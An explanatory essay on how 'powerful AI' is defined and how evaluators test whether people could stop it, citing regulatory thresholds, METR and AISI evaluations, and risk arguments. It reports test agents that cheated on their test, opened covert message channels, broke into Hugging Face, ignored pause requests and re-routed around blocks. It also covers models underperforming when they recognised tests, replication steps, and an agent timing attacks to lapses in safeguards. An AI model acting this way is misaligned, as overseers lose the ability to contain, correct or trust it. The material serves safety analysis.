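Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers models that can help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Neither threshold requires the model to pursue any goal. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. If the pathogen in the second disaster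 were a new design, making it would require a model nearer to CB-2.

Anthropic has a separate threshold for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Reaching it might leave people much less time before a later model became unstoppable, though it wouldn't make the first model unstoppable. As of October 2026, Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared that any model has reached the threshold.

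The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* deals with misalignment more directly. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company can't rule out that it will significantly undermine human control. It reaches the second level when the company can't rule this out even with automated systems monitoring the model's outputs, such as its written reasoning. A model might therefore reach a level because it is dangerous, or because the company doesn't understand it well enough to show that it is safe.

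The table compares these rules with the two clauses of the definition of powerful AI.

| Rule | Does it require steering? | Does it require that people could not stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, item A | No | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, item B | Only that the model acts without supervision | No |
| SB 53 and RAISE, item C | Not explicitly | Only its developer or user, and perhaps only briefly |
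| EU computing threshold | No | No |
| EU code, loss of control | No | Partly, since people can't *reliably* stop a model |
| International AI Safety Report, loss of control | No | Very nearly |
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | Yes, but only in cyberattacks | No |
| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's misalignment levels | Partly, since the model has to evade oversight | Partly, since the company can't rule it out |

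### Why the lines are narrow

SB 53 is unusually explicit about what makes a legal definition workable. It requires California's Department of Technology to review the size tests every year from 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training a model whether the law will cover them, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can check the answer.

Training computation is a more practical threshold than whether people could stop an AI model. A developer has to budget for computation in advance, the calculation is simple, and an outsider who knows roughly how many chips a company used, and for how long, can make a fair estimate. Nobody knows before training whether people could stop a model, and experts disagree about it afterwards. The answer can also change without any change to the model, for example when a government improves its cyber defences.

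But the amount of computation used in training isn't itself dangerous. Another recital of the AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the computing figure as an initial threshold that regulators should adjust over time and supplement with tests of capability. Better methods may let developers build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation. California's legislators foresaw this and wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The computing figure also doesn't measure how many copies of a model are running.

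Lists of specific dangers have a similar advantage, because a company can more easily test whether a model helps someone make a virus than whether it could take over the world. Different dangers also call for different precautions. A developer might block certain questions when a model crosses a biology threshold, and monitor the model's actions when it crosses a control threshold. With only a single threshold for "powerful AI", the developer wouldn't know which precaution to take.

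### Strong in combination

With separate thresholds, a system could be below all of them and still be very hard to stop. Suppose an agent can get past an obstacle by hacking, persuasion, bribery, fraud, legal action or earning enough money to buy what it needs. Each method works 40% of the time, and the threshold for each is 50%. If the agent tries all six and the results are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%.

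The real figure would probably be lower, because a failed hacking attempt might alert the people the system next tries to bribe. But a system is good at steering largely because it can switch methods, and testing each method separately doesn't measure that ability.

Such an agent could still fall under item C of SB 53, which applies to a model that evades control by any means, as long as the risk of serious harm is foreseeable. But if the developer relies on separate thresholds to foresee that risk, and the agent is below all of them, there may be nothing to prompt the developer to look further.

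The EU code does better on this point. Signatories have to set measurable tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They also have to judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, and they are supposed to leave a safety margin and go ahead only if it is. When they look for other risks, they are supposed to draw on a wider set of examples, including concentration of power, which might cover the would-be ruler. The code doesn't give a method for combining the separate results into an overall judgement, so two companies could reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

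## How could anyone tell that a system has this capacity?

The only direct way to find out whether people could stop an AI agent is to release it and try. Engineers can load a copy of a bridge until it breaks, but this test would have to be run in the real world. Stopping the agent would show only that it had failed once, perhaps through bad luck, and if people couldn't stop it, they would learn this too late to act on it.

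Evaluators therefore test some of the skills that an unstoppable system would need, and infer the rest. They measure how long a task a model can finish, whether it could copy itself, and whether it can take over a simulated network. In 2026 they also got unplanned evidence when AI agents broke into a real company's computers.

### How long a task can it finish?

METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model should complete half the time, where "length" means how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, runs an AI agent six times on each one, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

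chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a 30-minute one. Its chance reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because measuring one would require a great many very short tasks.

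*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that METR's estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours".

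METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours. Once a model completes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% lies beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky results can change the estimate a lot.

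A long horizon is evidence of steering, because METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new fault, and a model has to keep correcting course to finish it. But the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear goals and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean a model can act alone for 12 hours, since the hours measure how long the tasks take people.

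The average also hides gaps in ability. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If escaping human control required one of the tasks it always failed, a two-hour horizon would overstate the danger.

### Could it copy itself?

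The AI in the first disaster was hard to stop because copies of it were running on rented machines abroad. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills to set up copies of themselves in this way. Its *RepliBench* divides the task into four parts. The model has to get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtain money or computing power, install a working copy on new machines, and keep that copy running where people can't reach it. The 20 tests include signing up for a cloud-computing account and passing an identity check, and they mostly use simulated services instead of real ones.

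On 11 of these tests, the best model from early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the summer of 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were best at getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep them running. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence undetected. But that judgement covers models released up to October 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

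A success rate also depends on how many attempts a model gets. In an earlier round, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 tests, but AISI counted ten attempts as a success if any one of them worked. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A system trying to open a cloud account might be able to fail nine times and try again, but one trying to copy its weights out of a guarded data centre probably couldn't.

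AISI says that a model that can't do all the parts of replication probably can't replicate, but that a model that can do them all may still fail at the whole task. The first conclusion depends on the model working alone. In the earlier round, every model failed the identity check, which AISI thought would be a significant barrier to using ordinary financial services without human helpers. A model that could hire helpers might not need to pass the check.

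### Taking over a simulated network

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks for models to attack. One, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average.

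AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the older version. Ten attempts each are too few to show much. If we divided the nine successes at random among the 20 attempts, one version or the other would get at least six about 37% of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, so the improvement was probably real.

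Both networks were easy targets because the model started with access to them, nobody was defending them, and it faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. Failures are also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that a model may fail because it lacks hacking skills or because it can't keep a long plan going. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete the 32-step attack, so the range could do little to distinguish them from better models.

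AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI gave the models a goal but no method. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

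This is stronger evidence of steering than the 32-step attack, because the models had to find a route that the designers hadn't put there. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

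The median run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours. An attentive security team might notice an intruder and disconnect the network within either time. But it would have only slightly more than a third as long against GPT-6.2 Astra, so a defence that works against one model may be too slow for the next.

### The 2026 incidents

Tests of dangerous skills sometimes lead to real incidents. AISI has reported that agents behaved in unsanctioned ways in its own research environment during an exercise that ran seven models on two cyber ranges. A much larger incident began in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills.

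OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, though nobody had told them to. About 700 of these also took part, without being told to, in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

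Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents soon found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

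The incident is better evidence of steering than a test score, because people had set up some of the obstacles to contain the agents. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline an internal service that agents had been misusing. It then blocked some of the routes they had used and rebuilt the service, which erased their messages. By 8 July, agents in new test runs had found another way to exchange messages and another way onto the internet, so in Flint's terms the system had returned to its course after being disturbed.

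The agents also steered badly in some ways. OpenAI's scoring program didn't make the check they expected, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. They sometimes interfered with each other and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part. One agent stopped because it judged that an action was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted permission. The agents spent days acting on a false belief about their own test, so they don't seem ready to outmanoeuvre a government, although later models might make fewer such mistakes.

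People did contain the agents. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the tests, and by 23 July it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings. An internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, and when a security alert pointed to the tests on 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop. People could probably have stopped the agents before the break-in, but they saw no need to.

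This containment is also weak evidence about whether a system that resisted could be contained. The agents were trying to pass a test, not to stay running, and one company controlled the computers they ran on. In a summary of the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An agent that expected a shutdown might have hidden its activity or tried to copy itself elsewhere first.

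The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the account of the containment comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how its response looks.

### From the parts to the whole

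A small improvement at each step of a task can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, all of which have to work, and a model has an independent 90% chance of succeeding at each one. It will complete the attack about 3% of the time. If its chance at each step rises to 99%, it will complete the attack about 72% of the time. Someone who tested the steps separately would see only the rise from 90% to 99%, and could miss how much more likely the model had become to complete the attack.

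A second attempt can have the same effect as greater skill. A model with a 90% chance of completing each step in one try has a 99% chance in two, so if it can try every step twice, it will also complete the attack about 72% of the time. In "The Last Ones", nobody responds to a failed attempt, so the model can try again. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert a security team that closes the account the model was using, changes the passwords and starts looking for the intruder. Success rates on undefended ranges could therefore be far higher than a model would achieve on a defended network, even if the simulated machines are as hard to break into as real ones.

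Skills can also combine across agents. Wijk and colleagues found that agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An evaluator who tested one isolated agent would have missed this. OpenAI similarly concluded that agents can combine several minor weaknesses in defences into a route that people may overlook when they assess each weakness separately.

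On the other hand, lacking one skill may be enough to make a system fail, even if it has all the others it needs. If a model passed 60% of AISI's replication tests, the percentage doesn't show whether it needs only a little more skill or lacks something that the next few versions will lack too. But a missing skill is only reassuring if the system has no other way to get the same result. Evaluators can list the ways they have thought of, but the models in Zero Energy found one that its designers hadn't planned.

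Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. During AISI's replication tests, some models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, which made them look less capable than they were. AISI also searched more than 2,700 test records for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no model reasoning openly about doing so, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the search could miss a model that underperformed without writing down its reasons. AISI has confirmed that models can underperform subtly when asked to, and its methods for detecting this were less accurate on a more complex task.

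Test conditions can also exaggerate danger. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise computer systems in the same test could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is reassuring about the models' behavior in ordinary use, but it doesn't reduce their capabilities.

### What evidence would count?

None of the planned tests above had anyone trying to stop the model. Good evidence that a system was powerful would have to come from a contest against people who were. Evaluators could put it on a sealed network against a skilled team that knows it is coming, can disconnect machines and changes its defences after every round. If the system kept reaching its goal after the team blocked the method it relied on, it would be steering outcomes against opponents who respond. The test would also need simulated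 banks, suppliers and officials for the system to deal with, because hacking alone wouldn't be enough. Even then, beating one team on one network wouldn't show that it could beat everyone.

The best evidence that a system lacks this capacity would be repeated failure at a task essential to it, even after evaluators had tried hard to help the system succeed. They would need to give it enough time and computing power, because otherwise it may fail only for lack of them. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt.

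People's performance matters as much as the model's. A company could hold unannounced drills to see how quickly it can find and shut down every copy of a model. The drills could also test whether staff follow rules such as OpenAI's, which now expects those who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But a good result would only apply to models that the company controls. No company can shut down every copy of a model that anyone can download, and The Decoder reports that such models trail the leading closed models in hacking skills by four to seven months.

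Investigators could also learn more from real incidents. METR thinks they should ask whether an agent would have gone further in different circumstances, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could, for example, repeat the events of July in a sealed copy of the network, but this time let the agents discover that someone was about to shut them down.

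| Observation | Does it show steering? | Does it show whether people could stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| It finishes long software tasks | Yes, in software | Hardly at all |
| It takes over an undefended network | Yes, in hacking | Only if nobody responds |
| It beats a skilled team that keeps adapting | Yes, strongly | It suggests that similar teams would fail |
| It keeps failing at a skill it needs and can't replace | It shows a limit | It suggests that people could stop it |
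| Its developer shuts down every copy in a drill | No | It suggests that people could stop it, unless it learned to resist |
| It survives a worldwide effort to shut it down | Yes | Yes, but too late |

Evidence against the capacity is easier to find while models are weak. If a model can't install a copy of itself without help, it fails a necessary step, and evaluators can cite that failure. As models pass more of the component tests, evaluators lose this evidence, but the passes don't prove that people couldn't stop the models. GPT-6.2 Astra is in this position for hacking. It can break into a hardened network when nobody responds, but AISI's test didn't show what would happen if somebody did.

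## How does the choice of definition change an argument about risk?

Tests haven't settled whether people could stop the most capable AI systems, so judgments about the risk also rely on arguments. An argument can fail even if every sentence in it sounds true, because "powerful" can change its meaning from one sentence to the next. The word "heavy" does this in the following argument: a family car is a heavy vehicle, and heavy vehicles damage old bridges, so a family car will damage an old bridge. "Heavy" first means heavy compared with a bicycle, then heavy enough to damage a bridge, as a lorry is.

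### Premises that are true by definition

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse a short argument that AI threatens humanity. Its first premise is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and its second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes four "survival stories", each of which makes one premise false:

- *Technical plateau:* the science is too difficult, so nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
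- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

The paper defines "extremely powerful" AI systems as those with the kind of capabilities required to threaten humanity's survival. The claim that "extremely powerful AI could threaten our survival" is therefore true by definition, and it doesn't show that any such AI will exist. The second premise is not true by definition, because it also concerns what these systems will do. But the definition makes the first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful, harder to establish than it looks. Its defenders have to show that AI will keep improving and that the improved AI could overcome humanity's defences.

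Cappelen and colleagues offer more evidence that AI will improve than that it will threaten human survival. They note that language models have improved predictably as developers used more computing power, and that AI may speed up its own development. To connect this improvement with a threat to survival, they imagine millions of human-level AI systems controlling much of the economy and many weapons, and competing with people. This could happen, but only if people hand over the weapons, and trends in computing power are not evidence that they will.

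In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues consider AI systems of fairly low power that lead to human extinction over hundreds of years. They don't count this as a technical plateau, because the systems had enough power to cause extinction. That is consistent with their definition, but it means we might not be able to tell from a system's abilities whether it is extremely powerful until we see what it leads to.

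If "extremely powerful" means "unstoppable", oversight is impossible by definition, because people can't disable a system they can't stop. In one of the paper's examples, AI destroys humanity only if four survival stories all fail, and each has a 50% chance of success if the earlier ones fail. The chance of destruction is therefore 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If someone removes oversight, one of the four stories, and leaves the other figures alone, the chance rises to 0.5³, or 12.5%. The risk seems to double because of the definition, without any new information about AI.

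Keeping the old figures for the two plateaus is a mistake, because together they gave a 25% chance of AI that is extremely powerful in the weaker sense, which includes systems people could still stop. If people could stop half of those systems, whether aligned or not, the chance of unstoppable AI is 12.5%. If alignment then fails half the time, the chance of destruction is still 6.25%. Research on shutdown switches is worth as much as before, but it now helps by making the first premise false instead of the second.

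The four stories leave out a world in which AI keeps improving forever, with no scientific barrier and no ban, but defences improve just as fast, so no system ever gains the capabilities required to threaten humanity. In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Dung raises a similar problem about worlds with many superhuman AI systems, and warns that an incomplete list of survival stories may make the risk look too high. A fifth story with a 50% chance of success would halve the 6.25% risk to about 3%.

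Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add worlds with many AI systems to their list of ways humanity could survive, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. It would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason not on the list. But we know why people miss parties because it happens all the time. Nobody has experience of surviving extremely powerful AI, so a list of ways to survive it is more likely to have gaps.

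### How 5% can become 13%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith gives a probability for each of the six steps in his argument, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The table below compares his 2021 figures with two altered versions, one that starts treating the AI as unstoppable halfway through the argument and one that does so from the beginning.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's figure | Unstoppable from step 5 | Unstoppable throughout |
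|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build the relevant AI systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% | 26% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4. Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 65% |
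| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 12.8% | 5.1% |

In step 5, Carlsmith considers whether people could stop the AI. He gives the step only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the end of human power. After a disaster on that scale, governments might pass laws, sign treaties or ban certain systems. Carlsmith mentions that nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have largely avoided human cloning for ethical reasons.

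Suppose someone retells the argument with "powerful AI" in place of Carlsmith's APS systems. By step 5 they are thinking of AI that nobody can stop, so they put the chance that people fail to stop it at 100%. This one change raises the total from 5.1% to 12.8%. Carlsmith reports that his own central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, so the new total is above his range.

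But the 65% in step 1 was for a much broader group of systems, including a skilled AI hacker that defenders could contain. Fewer systems are unstoppable, so the first figure has to fall. If it falls to 26%, which is 40% of its old value, the total is 5.1% again. This assumes that the other figures stay the same, and they might not. For example, companies might be less eager to build a system if they knew that nobody could stop it, which would lower the figure in step 2.

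Even if an AI is unstoppable, 100% is too high a probability for step 5, because the system might use only part of its capacity. It could do a trillion dollars of damage while pursuing a limited aim and then leave people in charge of everything else.

The substitution is harder to notice in a shorter argument. Carlsmith also gives a version with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The last premise combines whether the systems seek power, whether anyone stops them and how bad the result is. If a reader raised the 20% because they were thinking of unstoppable AI, they would be assuming that people couldn't respond effectively, but this would be hard to notice without a separate estimate for that step.

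Carlsmith's later estimate of more than 10% is close to the altered total of 12.8%, but he had changed his mind about how likely the catastrophe was without changing how he defined it. Someone who saw only the old and new totals couldn't tell whether his judgment or his definition had changed.

### Forecasts of different events

Predictions of when AI will reach some level can also seem to conflict when they are about different levels. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel of experts' predictions from 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that,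 before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050.

The forecasting website Metaculus (2023) has a question about "weakly general AI", meaning one system that can do several things a typical college-educated person would find easy. One of them is passing for human in the kind of conversation test that would win a Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award. A second Metaculus question sets harder tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a Manifold prediction market that copies the second question's criteria, says the AI must pass for human in a two-hour conversation with text, images and audio, while the judges try to expose it as a machine.

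| Forecast in 2026 | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes several tests that are easy for most graduates | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | One system passes harder tests, including the two-hour conversation | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Most of the panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

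A person could consistently accept 2028 as the date for AI that passes for human in a conversation and 2050 for AI that beats top accountants, lawyers and engineers at their own work, since the first is much easier. Requiring AI to meet the standard in every occupation also makes a large difference. If AI had an independent 99% chance of meeting the standard in each of 100 occupations by some date, the chance that it met the standard in all of them would be only about 37%.

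The 2050 date is also conditional. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree before 2100. The experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 on the same condition. If we assume that the probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because medians from many people don't combine neatly.)

The forecasts also differ in who decides whether the event has happened. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* allows either a demonstration or a confident, credible statement by the system's developers. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts vote on it. A company's announcement could therefore settle the Metaculus question years before most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agrees that AGI exists.

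Forecasts can differ even when they use the same definition. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 33 people with a strong record of political forecasting used Metaculus's definition in 2022 and put the chance of AGI by 2048 at 25%. In 2026, Metaculus forecasters using the same definition put the chance at 50% by October 2032. Some of the difference probably comes from the four years of progress between the two forecasts, and some from who took part, since Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI.

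80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of AGI both too strict and too lax. The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other kinds of AI, so an AI might be able to do most remote jobs before it qualified. But it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI might qualify without being able to do most remote jobs. We therefore can't be sure which would come first, AGI by the Metaculus definition or AI that can do most remote jobs.

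None of these dates is a forecast of when people would become unable to stop an AI. A system that could do every office job but cost six times as much as the workers wouldn't be AGI on the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, but it would be no easier to stop than one that cost five times as much, which could qualify.

Similar estimates can be as misleading as different ones. Carlsmith's 5% looks close to the 6.25% that Cappelen and colleagues give in *AI Survival Stories*, but his estimate covers the period up to 2070, while theirs covers a few thousand years. A danger with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone each year has about a 5% chance of doing so within 50 years and a 95% chance within 3,000. The estimates also cover different outcomes. Cappelen and colleagues don't count a future in which AI systems govern humanity but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives,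 whereas Carlsmith thinks an unintended and permanent loss of power would very probably be an existential catastrophe.

### Takeover and disempowerment

Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that people don't automatically lose power when AI gains it, though an argument about the first may turn into one about the second. He distinguishes *power-to*, the capacity to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. A researcher who cures cancer gains power-to from the money the cure earns, but patients also gain it because they are healthier.

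The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that power would help them with most goals. That claim, like the POWER formula, is about power-to. The fear is that people will lose power, which follows directly only if the AI gains illegitimate power over them. So there is a gap in the argument that people will lose power because AI will gain it and one side's gain is always another's loss. Further premises might fill the gap, such as that an AI might take resources people need, or control people so that they can't interfere.

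Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means AI systems have illegitimate power over people. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops. Suppose AI systems spread across the galaxy but leave people in charge of a flourishing Earth. Humanity would be largely disenfranchised, since it would have no say in most of what civilisation does, but people could still live well.

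Powerful AI falls between power-to and power-over. If an AI can *secure* an outcome whatever people do, its abilities limit theirs, because they can't secure any outcome that rules it out. Bales thinks AI systems could plausibly control people if they were capable and numerous enough and had already gained crucial military, economic and political power. He is more interested in whether they would. Someone who defines powerful AI as unstoppable has therefore assumed most of what Bales considers relatively clear, and still has to argue for the harder claim that AI systems would take control.

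Predicting the most extreme kinds of disempowerment requires strong further assumptions. One is that some AI systems have very broad goals. A system trying to make as much money as possible, forever, has a reason to control everything, while one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute does not. Another is that force works better than trade. People could retaliate against an AI that attacked them, using any other AI systems they still controlled, but they might help one that paid them.

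People may be able to hurt an AI that they can't stop. Bales imagines people with weapons so destructive that even a selfish AI would rather leave them the Earth than fight for it. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar argument about deterrence between countries, and reply that deterrence requires the two sides to be roughly comparable, which people and a superintelligence might not be. That is a good objection if the AI can disarm people first, but an unstoppable AI can't necessarily do that.

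Bales concludes that the argument that AI would disempower humans is fairly strong if we accept Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's assumptions, but that existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. AI systems have become much more capable since he wrote this in 2024. Their higher test scores are evidence about whether AI could overpower people, but they don't settle whether it would have broad goals or prefer force to trade.

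### What people may overlook

The choice of definition also affects what people try to prevent. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. That is reasonable in an essay about AI that seeks power for itself, but a government that took 5% as the whole risk from AI might spend nothing on stopping a cultist from using AI to synthesize a pathogen.

Suppose misuse and misaligned AI each carry a 4% risk of catastrophe. Spending half of a budget on either risk would reduce it to 2%, and spending the whole budget would reduce it to 1%. If officials count only AI with its own goals as powerful and spend the whole budget on misalignment, the two risks add up to 5% (1% + 4%). If they split the budget equally, the risks add up to 4% (2% + 2%).

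A definition that covers any lethal AI has a different drawback. *AI Survival Stories* counts a system as extremely powerful whether a terrorist might use it to destroy humanity or the system might do so by itself. But two of the paper's four survival stories depend on the AI's own goals. The system that designed the pathogen had no goal of destroying humanity, so overseers looking for that goal would find nothing to disable. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some misuse is hard to classify, but they don't think this makes much difference to their analysis, since their model can include risks from other causes. That may be true of the total risk, but the cause matters a lot to someone choosing between a lie detector for AI systems and a law on ordering DNA.

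People who treat all lethal AI alike may also underestimate an opponent that can plan. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each of which is down on one day in ten, at random. All three are down together on about one day in 1,000, so an accident on a random day has only a 0.1% chance of getting past them. An agent that can see when the safeguards are down can wait for such a day, and the chance of at least one within ten years is about 97%. Carlsmith warns that a misaligned system might behave well long after its release because an open attempt to gain power isn't yet worth the risk.

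Near misses can also be interpreted in different ways. Cappelen and colleagues describe an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Someone who worries only about unstoppable AI might find the events of 2030 reassuring, since people did stop the system. Cappelen and colleagues would rather prepare to use accidents and near misses to win support for a ban. They don't suggest causing accidents, but they accept that preventing a small one could have a hidden drawback.

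### One demanding definition or several narrow ones?

People could reserve "powerful AI" for systems that could steer the world without anyone being able to stop them. Forecasters would then be answering the same question, and nobody could slip from a weaker meaning to a stronger one. People might also be less likely to ignore a warning that a system was close to escaping control, because they would hear the phrase less often than if it covered every program that could help to kill someone. A single definition would also cover the agent described earlier, which is below every separate threshold but still very hard to stop.

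A definition can refer to this capacity even if nobody can test for it until it may be too late, because the definition doesn't have to serve as the test. Doctors can define a heart attack precisely and still measure blood pressure years earlier to assess the risk of one.

The objection that one demanding definition leaves out gradual harm is harder to answer. Cappelen and colleagues discuss two points from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. One is that people might survive with permanently poor lives, which the definition of existential risk in *AI Survival Stories* doesn't include. The other is that a risk might build up so gradually that no single year of AI development seemed dangerous enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes later development more likely, so a cautious decision-maker should count that effect. This is sensible, but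 it requires people to pay attention to systems long before those systems meet the demanding definition.

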